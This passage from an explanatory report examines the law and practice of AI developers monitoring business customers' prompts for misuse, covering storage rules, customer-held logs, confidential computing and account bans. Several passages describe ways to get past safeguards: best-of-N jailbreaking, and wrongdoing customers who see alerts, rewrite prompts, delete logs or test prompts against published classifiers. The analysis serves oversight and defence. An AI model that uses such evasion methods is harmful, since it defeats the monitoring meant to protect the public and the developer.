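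Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks' contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier processes and stores data. For critical functions, the bank and its regulator must have the right to inspect the supplier. An AI developer that sells to European banks may therefore have to let the banks and their regulators examine how it stores and reviews the banks' prompts.

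Before entering a client's information into an AI tool, lawyers have to consider what the tool does with it. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into AI tools that learn from it. A tool that stores the information without training on it is less likely to disclose it to other users, but an opponent in a lawsuit can still request the stored copy.

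### American wiretap and stored-communications law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its federal Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications in transit. The Act usually allows interception if one party has consented, so if a bank puts Claude behind the chat window on its website, the bank's consent will normally be enough. The Act also lets providers of communication services intercept messages when this is necessary to run the service or protect their rights and property.

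California requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, so the developer's role matters again. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google because its AI had listened to the calls and helped the companies' agents respond. Google argued that it was only those companies' tool. Judge Rita Lin let the lawsuit proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. Other judges in California have instead asked whether the supplier actually used the data.

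A developer that stores chats to search them for its own safety purposes would be in a weaker position than Google under either test. It would argue that a user who types to a chatbot is communicating with the company that runs it, so nobody has intercepted anything. Before the chat begins, the bank can reduce both companies' risk by telling users who will receive their messages and asking them to agree.

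The Stored Communications Act lets a provider look at messages stored on its own system but restricts disclosing them to others. The provider may disclose content with consent, to protect its rights and property, or to alert the authorities to an emergency that threatens someone's life. Congress passed the Act in 1986 with email and rented computer storage in mind, and it's unclear whether it covers every AI service. If it applies, it barely limits a developer's monitoring of its own service but makes it harder to share suspicious prompts with other developers.

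### What the EU Data Act adds

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals more with access to data than with secrecy. Its best-known rules cover connected products that record data about their use, such as cars, tractors and hospital monitors. The user can demand that data and have the company holding it pass it to someone else. The company also needs a contract with the user before it can use any of the non-personal data.

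The EU Data Act does not cover the hospital's discharge letters, because a model reached through an API is not a connected product. It may cover a voice assistant built on Claude that controls the hospital's beds, because the Act includes virtual assistants that interact with connected products. Even then, the user's right covers data from the product but not what the model infers from that data. The Act gives a developer no right to obtain a customer's logs, and the GDPR prevails wherever the Act conflicts with it.

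The Data Act also makes it easier to change cloud providers. A customer can give two months' notice, after which the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. The provider must also let the customer export its data and then erase that data afterwards. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules cover services that offer flexible computing resources on demand, which clearly includes cloud platforms such as AWS and probably includes many hosted models, though the definition does not mention AI.

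If the Data Act's rules do apply, they may conflict with monitoring. Anthropic promises in its addendum to delete a customer's data within 30 days of the end of the contract, but it may keep what it needs "to combat harmful use of the Services". The Data Act requires contracts to guarantee full erasure of the customer's exportable data once the period for retrieving it has ended. A bank that switched providers could therefore demand the deletion of prompts that Anthropic's investigators still wanted. OpenAI's addendum avoids most of this conflict because it lets the company keep personal data after the contract only where the law requires it.

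The right to switch makes it cheaper for the bank to leave a developer whose monitoring it dislikes, but does not guarantee the bank an equally good model elsewhere or let it take a copy of Claude with it.

### When a court demands the logs

Data stored for safety can be used for quite different purposes. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train their models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their work, and feared that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where users had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. A district judge upheld the order in June.

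The preservation order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers on standard terms, whose logs OpenAI normally deletes after 30 days. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. Few of the people affected had any connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months.

If the hospital had been sending its 400 letters a day to OpenAI's API on standard terms, the number stored would have grown from 12,000 to about 66,000 by that date. The hospital could have done little about it. The GDPR allows a company to process data to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer data is not enforceable in the EU merely because the court issued it. But OpenAI had to obey an American court,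 which could have punished it for destroying the logs.

Courts can order companies to hand over user data as well as preserve it. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

A court can order a developer to keep data it would otherwise delete. A customer that agrees to 30 days of storage therefore accepts a small risk of much longer storage and of disclosure in someone else's lawsuit. This is a strong reason for customers to prefer zero data retention, even if they trust the developer's staff completely.

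### Laws that require monitoring

Some laws require developers or customers to watch for harm or to act when they find it. The EU AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients.

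| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
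| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Report within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Companies that offer such services to the public | Act against illegal use, keep records and report it | 15 August 2023 |
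| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online service providers | Report material they know of and preserve it for a year | Already in force |

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review reported. The duties will now apply first to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and later to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

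These duties often fall on the customer. If the bank builds its loan assistant on Claude and uses it to decide who is creditworthy, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. It has to monitor the system, keep the logs and report serious incidents. Anthropic supplied the model and may have to help, but the high-risk rules do not require Anthropic to store the bank's prompts. The hospital's letter-writing assistant is probably not high-risk, unless the hospital also uses it for something like emergency triage.

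China's rules go further: a company that finds users breaking the law with its service must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, keep the relevant records and report them to the authorities. The rules also forbid companies to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a business that uses a model only for its own work.

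In the United States, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Since 2024, it has had to preserve the reported content for a year instead of 90 days. But the statute expressly does not require providers to search for such material. One reason is the constitutional risk that courts would treat companies forced to search as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. OpenAI's scans of uploaded images therefore go beyond what this law requires.

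### Where duties to watch meet duties to delete

Many of the apparent conflicts are manageable. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, and it does not require them to include the full text of every exchange. The bank could record when the assistant ran, which version it used, what it recommended and whether a loan officer overruled it. That may be enough to investigate a faulty decision without keeping a second copy of every income statement.

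A developer that wants to search many customers' prompts for misuse faces a harder conflict. Under the Meta ruling, a company may be able to justify processing that a legal obligation makes necessary, even if it could not rely on its own interests. Developers of models with systemic risk might point to the AI Act, which obliges them to reduce those risks and track serious incidents. A regulator could reply that the Act does not mention storing every customer's prompts for 30 days, and that a developer could meet its duties by testing the model and taking reports from customers. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR's protection of health data largely intact. The Act permits some use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI systems, but not to search for hackers.

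Legislators could settle this with a statute specifying which developers must monitor, what they may store, for how long, and who may read it. Such a law could provide the "substantial public interest" basis that a developer acting as a controller now lacks for processing the hospital's letters. It would also have to address court orders, because a 30-day storage limit gives patients little protection if a foreign judge can suspend it.

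## The 2026 dispute over storing prompts, and monitoring with customer-held logs

European and American law allow developers, within limits, to store business customers' prompts for safety purposes. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring storage for its most capable models. Many customers objected, and OpenAI offered an alternative in August. By late November, both companies were introducing systems that search for misuse in customer-held logs, which are prompts and replies kept in storage that the customer controls.

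### Thirty days on every platform

Under the rule, Anthropic or its cloud partner keeps every prompt and reply for 30 days when a customer uses what Anthropic calls a covered model. The covered models are Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5, their successors and any future model Anthropic considers similarly capable. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards, so Anthropic sells it more widely.

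This affected organisations with zero data retention, but not individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. If the bank in the earlier example bought directly from Anthropic, it could turn on storage in one workspace to use Fable 5 and keep zero data retention in the others. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, it would have needed a separate Azure subscription.

Anthropic wanted the logs partly to detect repeated attempts to defeat its safeguards. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping the model will answer one. If each version had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 versions would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A classifier that examines one request at a time might miss the version that worked, but stored logs would show the hundreds of failed attempts.

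Anthropic gave a second reason in a risk report on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, attackers had used compromised accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

The risk report also described a mistake that Anthropic could check for misuse only because it had stored transcripts. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. The mistake affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had retained and found no concerning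 misuse.

Anthropic predicted in its August report that the storage rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it accepted that risk, but this doesn't show that the rule works.

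There was little evidence that the covered models had been misused. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which the 30-day rule does not cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which it attributed to their safeguards. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months, and attackers may have used it undetected. The rule was a precaution against attacks that Anthropic thought these models would make possible.

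### Customers who held back

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing the questions. Business customers worried about product plans, unreleased financial figures and information they held for their own clients. In CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Ashish Nagar, who runs LevelAI, advised businesses not to depend on a public model for critical work because "this stuff can be cut off anytime". LevelAI sells AI for customer service, so he had a commercial interest in that advice.

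On 14 September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information that several large customers had set limits. Global Security Mag gives the details:

- The data-analysis company Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the latest Claude model in its own software.
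- The chip maker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects.
- The consultancy Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work that involved proprietary software.

These restrictions suggest that the commercial risk was real, but they do not show how much revenue Anthropic lost. Nvidia also has its own models to promote. Some customers were also worried about usage metadata. Developers collect it even under zero data retention, so moving the content logs to the customer does not address this concern. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI uses the metadata to understand how customers use its services, and that Anthropic describes its own data as aggregated and anonymised.

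Security specialists disagreed about whether the customers were being reasonable. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that the reaction was "kind of insane" and resembled early fears about cloud computing. He argued that businesses already keep database, email and activity logs, and that anyone with more sensitive data can run an open-weight model. Donald McFarlane of Xcape compared the developer to someone who looks after another person's property and may use it only as agreed. He warned that thousands of mundane exchanges can together reveal something extremely sensitive.

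McFarlane's warning and Anthropic's argument both rest on the fact that comparing many requests can reveal what no single request does, whether that is an attack or a planned merger. A customer therefore has good reason to worry about who compares its prompts, even if no individual prompt is particularly secret.

### OpenAI's scans without readers

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that some developers had begun to require storage and promised that OpenAI would continue to offer zero data retention. If the bank used OpenAI's API with this system, a request would go through these steps:

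1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check the prompt and reply as they pass.
2. The prompt and reply go into storage that the bank controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related exchanges together.
4. If they find a worrying pattern, the bank gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. The bank can investigate in its own records and may share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

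Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of a pattern the system could find. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary security engineer, but together they might point to an attack.

"Zero data retention" now means only that OpenAI keeps no copy of the text. The bank has to keep one for the system to work, and it also has to set up the storage and meet other technical requirements. This gives the bank control over the text and makes it responsible for protecting it.

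OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Its current terms include a similar arrangement called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", in which OpenAI stores encrypted logs that its staff normally may not read. OpenAI can impose this on a customer by declaring a model ineligible for zero data retention and notifying the customer in writing. The terms do not specify who holds the keys, and refer customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper.

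Another arrangement, Safety Retention, allows OpenAI's staff to read some of the text. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer, for particular models, if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's contract. It must again give advance written notice, and the rest of the customer's content is unaffected.

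This right makes OpenAI's promise of zero data retention conditional. OpenAI will tell a customer before changing the arrangement, but the customer cannot be certain that OpenAI will never read its prompts. The right is useful for public safety because a category and a severity level may be too little information to justify cutting off a hospital or a power company. The published terms do not define "severe risk activity" or give the customer an independent body to appeal to.

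### Anthropic moves the logs to its customers

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would let businesses hold the 30-day logs themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, the company had been developing this option for months with customers in highly regulated industries. So OpenAI's preview probably did not cause the change, but it gave customers another supplier to turn to.

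Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes three controls that a customer can turn on separately: storage in its own cloud account, encryption with its own keys, and fully automated review. If a customer doesn't turn on fully automated review, Anthropic's staff may still be able to review flagged conversations.

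An early version followed on 23 November. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which performs occasional "15-minute scans" of the logs for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. If it finds either, the customer receives an alert with details of the transcript and decides how to respond.

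Anthropic also gets an alert, but not access to the transcript. In its September announcement, it had mentioned only that flags went directly to the customer. The alert matters when the customer is careless or dishonest, because Anthropic at least learns that something may be wrong.

Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. For at least 12 weeks, Anthropic gave up storage for these customers that it had in August called "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. It may have considered them unlikely to misuse its models, but one of its main reasons for requiring storage was stolen keys, which can also be taken from honest customers such as banks. The exemption suggests Anthropic was willing to accept some loss of detection to keep important customers.

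The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the newer designs.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | With Anthropic or a cloud partner | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud partner, though eligible customers may use their own | The customer | The customer | The customer in the August plan; unspecified in the current terms |
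| What scans the logs | Automated safety systems, over a 30-day period | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider in occasional scans | OpenAI's automated systems, across related exchanges | The same systems, on flagged content and a sample of requests |
| What the customer receives | No alert promised | An alert with details of the transcript | A full alert | A full alert in the August plan |
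| What the developer receives | Flagged content, through a controlled path | An alert without the transcript | Category and severity | Category and severity |
| Who may read the text | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it |
| Main exceptions | Flagged content kept for up to two years | Possible review by Anthropic if the customer does not choose fully automated review | Suspected child sexual abuse images; Safety Retention | Suspected child sexual abuse images; legal duties |

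Under the new system, it should matter less where a customer buys Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled the 30-day rule differently, but Anthropic promises equivalent controls on all three platforms, with the logs in the customer's own account. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer. Customers must still apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing the form does not guarantee access.

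The larger cost may be staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to deal with the alerts. At the error rate and review time assumed earlier, a large bank that sends a million requests a day would spend about 83 hours a day on false alarms. The scans therefore have to be much more selective than a typical classifier, or the bank will start to ignore the alerts. Neither company's announcement included a false-alarm rate.

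### How confidential computing works

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that in both designs, a program written by the developer has to decrypt and read the logs, wherever they are stored. A customer may want proof that the program does nothing else with the text, and confidential computing can provide part of that proof.

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. A model can't normally work on encrypted text, so the machine running it decrypts each prompt first, and an administrator of that machine could copy the prompt from memory. Confidential computing processes the data inside isolated hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware prevents the operating system, other programs and the machine's administrators from reading that data.

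Large models run mainly on specialised chips called accelerators, so the protection has to extend to them. A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs considers both accelerators with built-in protection and ordinary accelerators connected to an enclave on the machine's main processor.

The customer is usually far from the machine and cannot inspect it. Attestation gives it cryptographic evidence of what is running there. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a protocol for Nvidia's H100 accelerator:

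1. The customer's device and the enclave exchange temporary public keys. Each combines the other's public key with its own private key to calculate the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out.
2. The enclave proves that it is a genuine H100 running in its confidential mode. Typically, the chip signs a report with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and the customer checks the signature.
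3. The two sides encrypt and sign their messages. They also include a nonce, a number used only once, so that an attacker cannot record a message and send it again later.

A useful report also includes a hash of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. The customer compares this hash with the hash of the program it approved and sends its data only if they match. The report must also be tied to the enclave's temporary key. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show the customer a report from a genuine enclave while receiving the data on an unprotected machine.

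Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that this can also protect the developer. A developer can release its encrypted weights only to an enclave that has passed attestation, so the people who run the machine cannot copy the model. This could make it safer to place a proprietary model in a customer's data centre, but the developer would then depend on the enclave to keep its safety checks in place.

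Attestation proves that a particular program is running on a particular kind of hardware, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved program sent every prompt to the developer, the hash would still match, so someone has to examine the code and confirm that it produces that hash. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. The guarantee is therefore weaker than end-to-end encryption between two people, where only the sender and the recipient can read the message.

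### Safety checks inside the enclave

A developer could run its classifiers in the same enclave as the model. The classifiers would read the unencrypted prompt and reply, but only the reply and a short alert would leave the enclave. So that sessions could be compared later, the enclave would write encrypted logs to the customer's storage. A scanning program in another enclave would request the decryption key, and the customer's software would release it only if attestation showed that the program was an approved version.

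The size of an alert limits how much it can reveal. If there are 16 categories of misuse and four levels of severity, each alert is one of 64 possible messages, or six bits of information, which is too little to contain a patient's discharge letter. But a single alert could still reveal a lot if the developer chose the categories badly. For example, the developer would learn something valuable from every alert in a category defined as "discusses buying a competitor". Customers therefore need to know what the scanner looks for as well as what it sends.

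If a developer published its classifiers, criminals could test their prompts against them until none set off an alert. Instead, an independent auditor could inspect the classifiers in confidence and publish the hashes of approved versions, so that customers could check that a version was approved without seeing its code.

Updates make this harder because every change to a classifier produces a new hash, which someone has to approve. If the bank or its auditor takes a month to approve each version, the scanner will always be a month behind. If they approve versions automatically, attestation proves much less. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom to trust. He argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks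 without routine human access, and describes the field as open to exploration.

### OpenAI's pilot of Private Inference

Private Safety Processing limits what OpenAI's staff can learn from stored text. Private Inference is meant to also hide the text from OpenAI while the model processes it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a closed test of Private Inference on 25 November. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, says it uses confidential computing in a way similar to Apple's system for handling Siri requests in the cloud. The report also says that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September.

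OpenAI plans to offer both in a package called Private Intelligence. If the protection works, even an OpenAI engineer with full control of the machine could not read the bank's prompts, and OpenAI would have to run its safety checks inside the protected hardware. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI did not disclose the implementation, the participants, a launch date or a price. The project's leader said the company was acquiring more confidential-computing capacity to expand it.

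Anthropic has published research on the same idea, which it calls confidential inference. This approach would keep sensitive data encrypted except while it is being processed. Anthropic described the work as an early sketch and did not commit to a product.

### What outsiders have checked

The companies claim that their staff cannot read customers' text and that their software can still find serious misuse, and these two claims need different evidence.

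Customers can test part of the first claim. A bank can confirm where its logs are, who holds the keys and which programs have opened the files. Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said in Help Net Security that Anthropic's system provided "exactly what we asked for". Eight members of a group of large financial institutions had helped to define who holds the data, what data automated review can access and when a person may read it. These customers are knowledgeable and have a strong interest in privacy, so their approval is good evidence that the design meets their needs.

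It provides little information about detection, because banks see only the alerts they receive and can't tell which attacks the software missed. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, whom Help Net Security describes as a self-selected group of large buyers. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* examined the plans in August, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software used to classify activity as unsafe.

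Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking a different monitoring system, which covers Anthropic's internal use of its models. ai.rud.is reports that the tester found several new vulnerabilities and that Anthropic had since patched some of them. In a comparable test of customer-held logs, testers could harmlessly imitate an attack from a real customer's account, then record whether the software detected it, how long that took and who received the alert.

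### A thief with an honest customer's key

If a contractor accidentally published the bank's API key, a thief could use it to have Claude search for weaknesses in the bank's network. Each request might resemble ordinary security work. With zero data retention and no cross-session monitoring, the best clue to the theft may be an unusual pattern of use at night.

With customer-held logs, the scanning software can connect the requests and alert the bank. The bank's security team can read the transcripts, ask whether anyone has hired testers, and disable the key within minutes. Under the original 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers would have found it much harder to tell a thief from a tester. The bank also has a strong reason to act, because it is the victim. In this case, customer-held logs may work better than logs held by the developer.

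If the scans don't run often enough, an attack as fast as the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic reported could still be over before the first alert. A thief who takes over the bank's cloud account might also delete the logs or turn off the alerts, since both are in the environment under attack. The bank could reduce this danger by keeping the logs in a separate account where nobody can alter them for 30 days. Anthropic's own alert would also help if someone there called the bank.

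Thieves can also spread their work across several victims. Suppose a thief steals access keys from ten companies and sends three suspicious requests through each company's account, and the software raises an alert after five. A developer that held all the logs could connect the 30 requests. If each company's logs are under its own encryption key and the software scans them separately, none of the companies receives an alert. Anthropic says its system can correlate activity across accounts, but it does not explain in its announcement whether this includes accounts that belong to different customers. Instead of holding the logs, a developer could compare coded fingerprints of the text, if customers allowed these to leave their storage.

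### An employee who misuses the bank's account

Suppose that one of the bank's programmers uses Claude to write malware for an attack on another company. The scanner checks for offensive hacking, so it has a fair chance of detecting this. The developer sees only the bank's account and perhaps an internal user number. The bank can identify the programmer, examine his other activity, suspend him and call the police.

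Many banks already monitor their staff for this kind of behaviour, and alerts about Claude can go to the same team. The system fails if the alert goes to the culprit or a friend of the culprit. A programmer who manages the bank's cloud storage might also be able to delete the evidence. The bank therefore needs different people to administer the logs and review them, just as it would have one employee make a payment and another approve it.

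The scanner is more likely to miss less dramatic misconduct. It might not check for a loan officer asking the assistant to invent an applicant's income, for example, because that involves neither weapons development nor a stolen key. The bank could search its own logs for fraud because it has the loan files, which the developer lacks.

The bank may also prefer to keep quiet, because an employee's attack on another company could lead to a lawsuit and a fraud in the loan department could worry regulators. If the bank dismisses the programmer and tells nobody, the victim may never learn how the attack happened. The developer's alert puts some outside pressure on the bank, but the developer's staff cannot tell from the category and severity whether the bank dealt with the problem.

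### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

Customer-held logs are weakest when the customer's management is behind the misuse. For example, a company could present itself as a security consultancy but hack its clients' competitors. If it passed the developer's checks and was allowed to hold its own logs, it could use Claude for its attacks. When the scanner found a pattern, the detailed alert would go to the people carrying out the attacks.

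They learn that the developer's software has flagged them, and roughly which requests triggered the flag. They can change their prompts, move to another model or delete the logs. If the developer asks for an explanation, they can send only a few harmless transcripts. A careful design could make the logs impossible to alter and treat missing logs as a reason to suspend access, but the company would still choose how to explain the logs.

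The developer might have noticed the misuse, but it has little evidence. Under the original 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could have opened the flagged conversations. Now they receive an alert without a transcript, so they cannot tell an illegal break-in from one that a client paid for. OpenAI has its Safety Retention power, but it must first give the company written notice. It could then read only what the company sent after the notice, when a careful criminal would avoid suspicious requests. The notice would still be useful if it persuaded the company to stop.

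Developers can reduce this danger by choosing who gets these arrangements. OpenAI has to approve customers for zero data retention, and Anthropic confirms that customers are eligible for its system. These checks should exclude many new front companies, but not a well-known customer that later breaks the rules, such as the Israeli defence ministry in Microsoft's case. Large customers are also the most likely to obtain strong privacy terms.

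A developer that suspects such a customer can suspend the customer's access, but would have to decide based only on a category and a severity level. If the customer appeals, only the customer will have the transcripts.

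## What developers do when monitoring finds a problem

The argument's fourth premise is that when monitoring turns up something suspicious, the developer intervenes, and does so in the right cases. Interventions can range from refusing a single request to withdrawing a model from every customer.

### From refusing a request to withdrawing a model

| Measure | Speed once decided | Reversibility | Harm if the alarm was false |
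|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | Immediate | The user can ask again | Usually one lost answer |
| Warning | Minutes | Easy to retract | Annoyance or worry |
| Slowing or limiting an account | Minutes | The developer can raise the limit again | Delays, or failures at busy times |
| Removing a capability | Minutes to days | The developer can turn it back on | Software that depends on it stops working |
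| Suspension | Minutes | Access returns, but lost working time does not | All of the customer's users lose the model |
| Ban | Minutes | Usually only through an appeal | Lasting loss of the service |
| Report to the authorities | Hours to days | None once the police have the information | A police visit or an investigation |
| Withdrawal for everyone | Minutes to hours | The developer can restore the model | Every customer loses it |

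Deciding how to respond can take days if someone has to read the conversations first. In the meantime, the developer can limit the account, which does less damage than a suspension if the customer turns out to be innocent.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the customer uses the model for. If a developer wrongly suspends a hospital's access, doctors who use the model to draft discharge letters can write them by hand for a day, but a hospital that uses it to sort emergency patients may be in serious trouble. Even a refusal can do damage if it stops an agent halfway through updating a database.

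Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to that model, the company notifies the user and sends the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked can therefore still get an answer from the weaker model.

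OpenAI can also stop a user from sharing particular content, or restrict access to a customised version of ChatGPT. OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's past record when it chooses a measure, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

Unlike milder measures, a ban leaves the developer unable to see what the person does next, unless the developer recognises them when they return under another name. The developer must decide separately whether to tell the police.

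### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, more than double the figure for the previous half-year.

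Appeals also became more successful. No AI Lockout, a campaign by users who object to account bans, cites Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, a success rate of about 3 percent. The rate rose to nearly 11 percent in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate from these figures. The 42,000 reversals are less than 0.4 percent of all bans. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But some innocent users will have given up or opened another account instead of appealing. Some appeals also concern bans from an earlier period, so the two counts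 don't match exactly.

The totals also don't give the reasons for the bans. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Banning a student who signed up from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as banning a member of a ransomware gang. One operator can also account for thousands of bans, as with the distillation network that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The increase in 2026 could reflect more misuse, better detection, more users or more automated sign-ups.

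The figures also don't separate individual subscribers from business customers, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic is slower to confront its most valuable customers. Readers would learn more from knowing how many of its hundred largest customers its systems had flagged for serious misuse, and what it did about each.

OpenAI's page on enforcement describes its measures and its appeal process but gives no counts of bans, appeals or reversals.

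Reports to the authorities are much rarer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84 percent came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with a list of known abuse images. The law specifies what the company must report in these cases and to whom, but OpenAI had to make a much harder judgement about a teenager in British Columbia.

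### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured.

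OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation and banned the account, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

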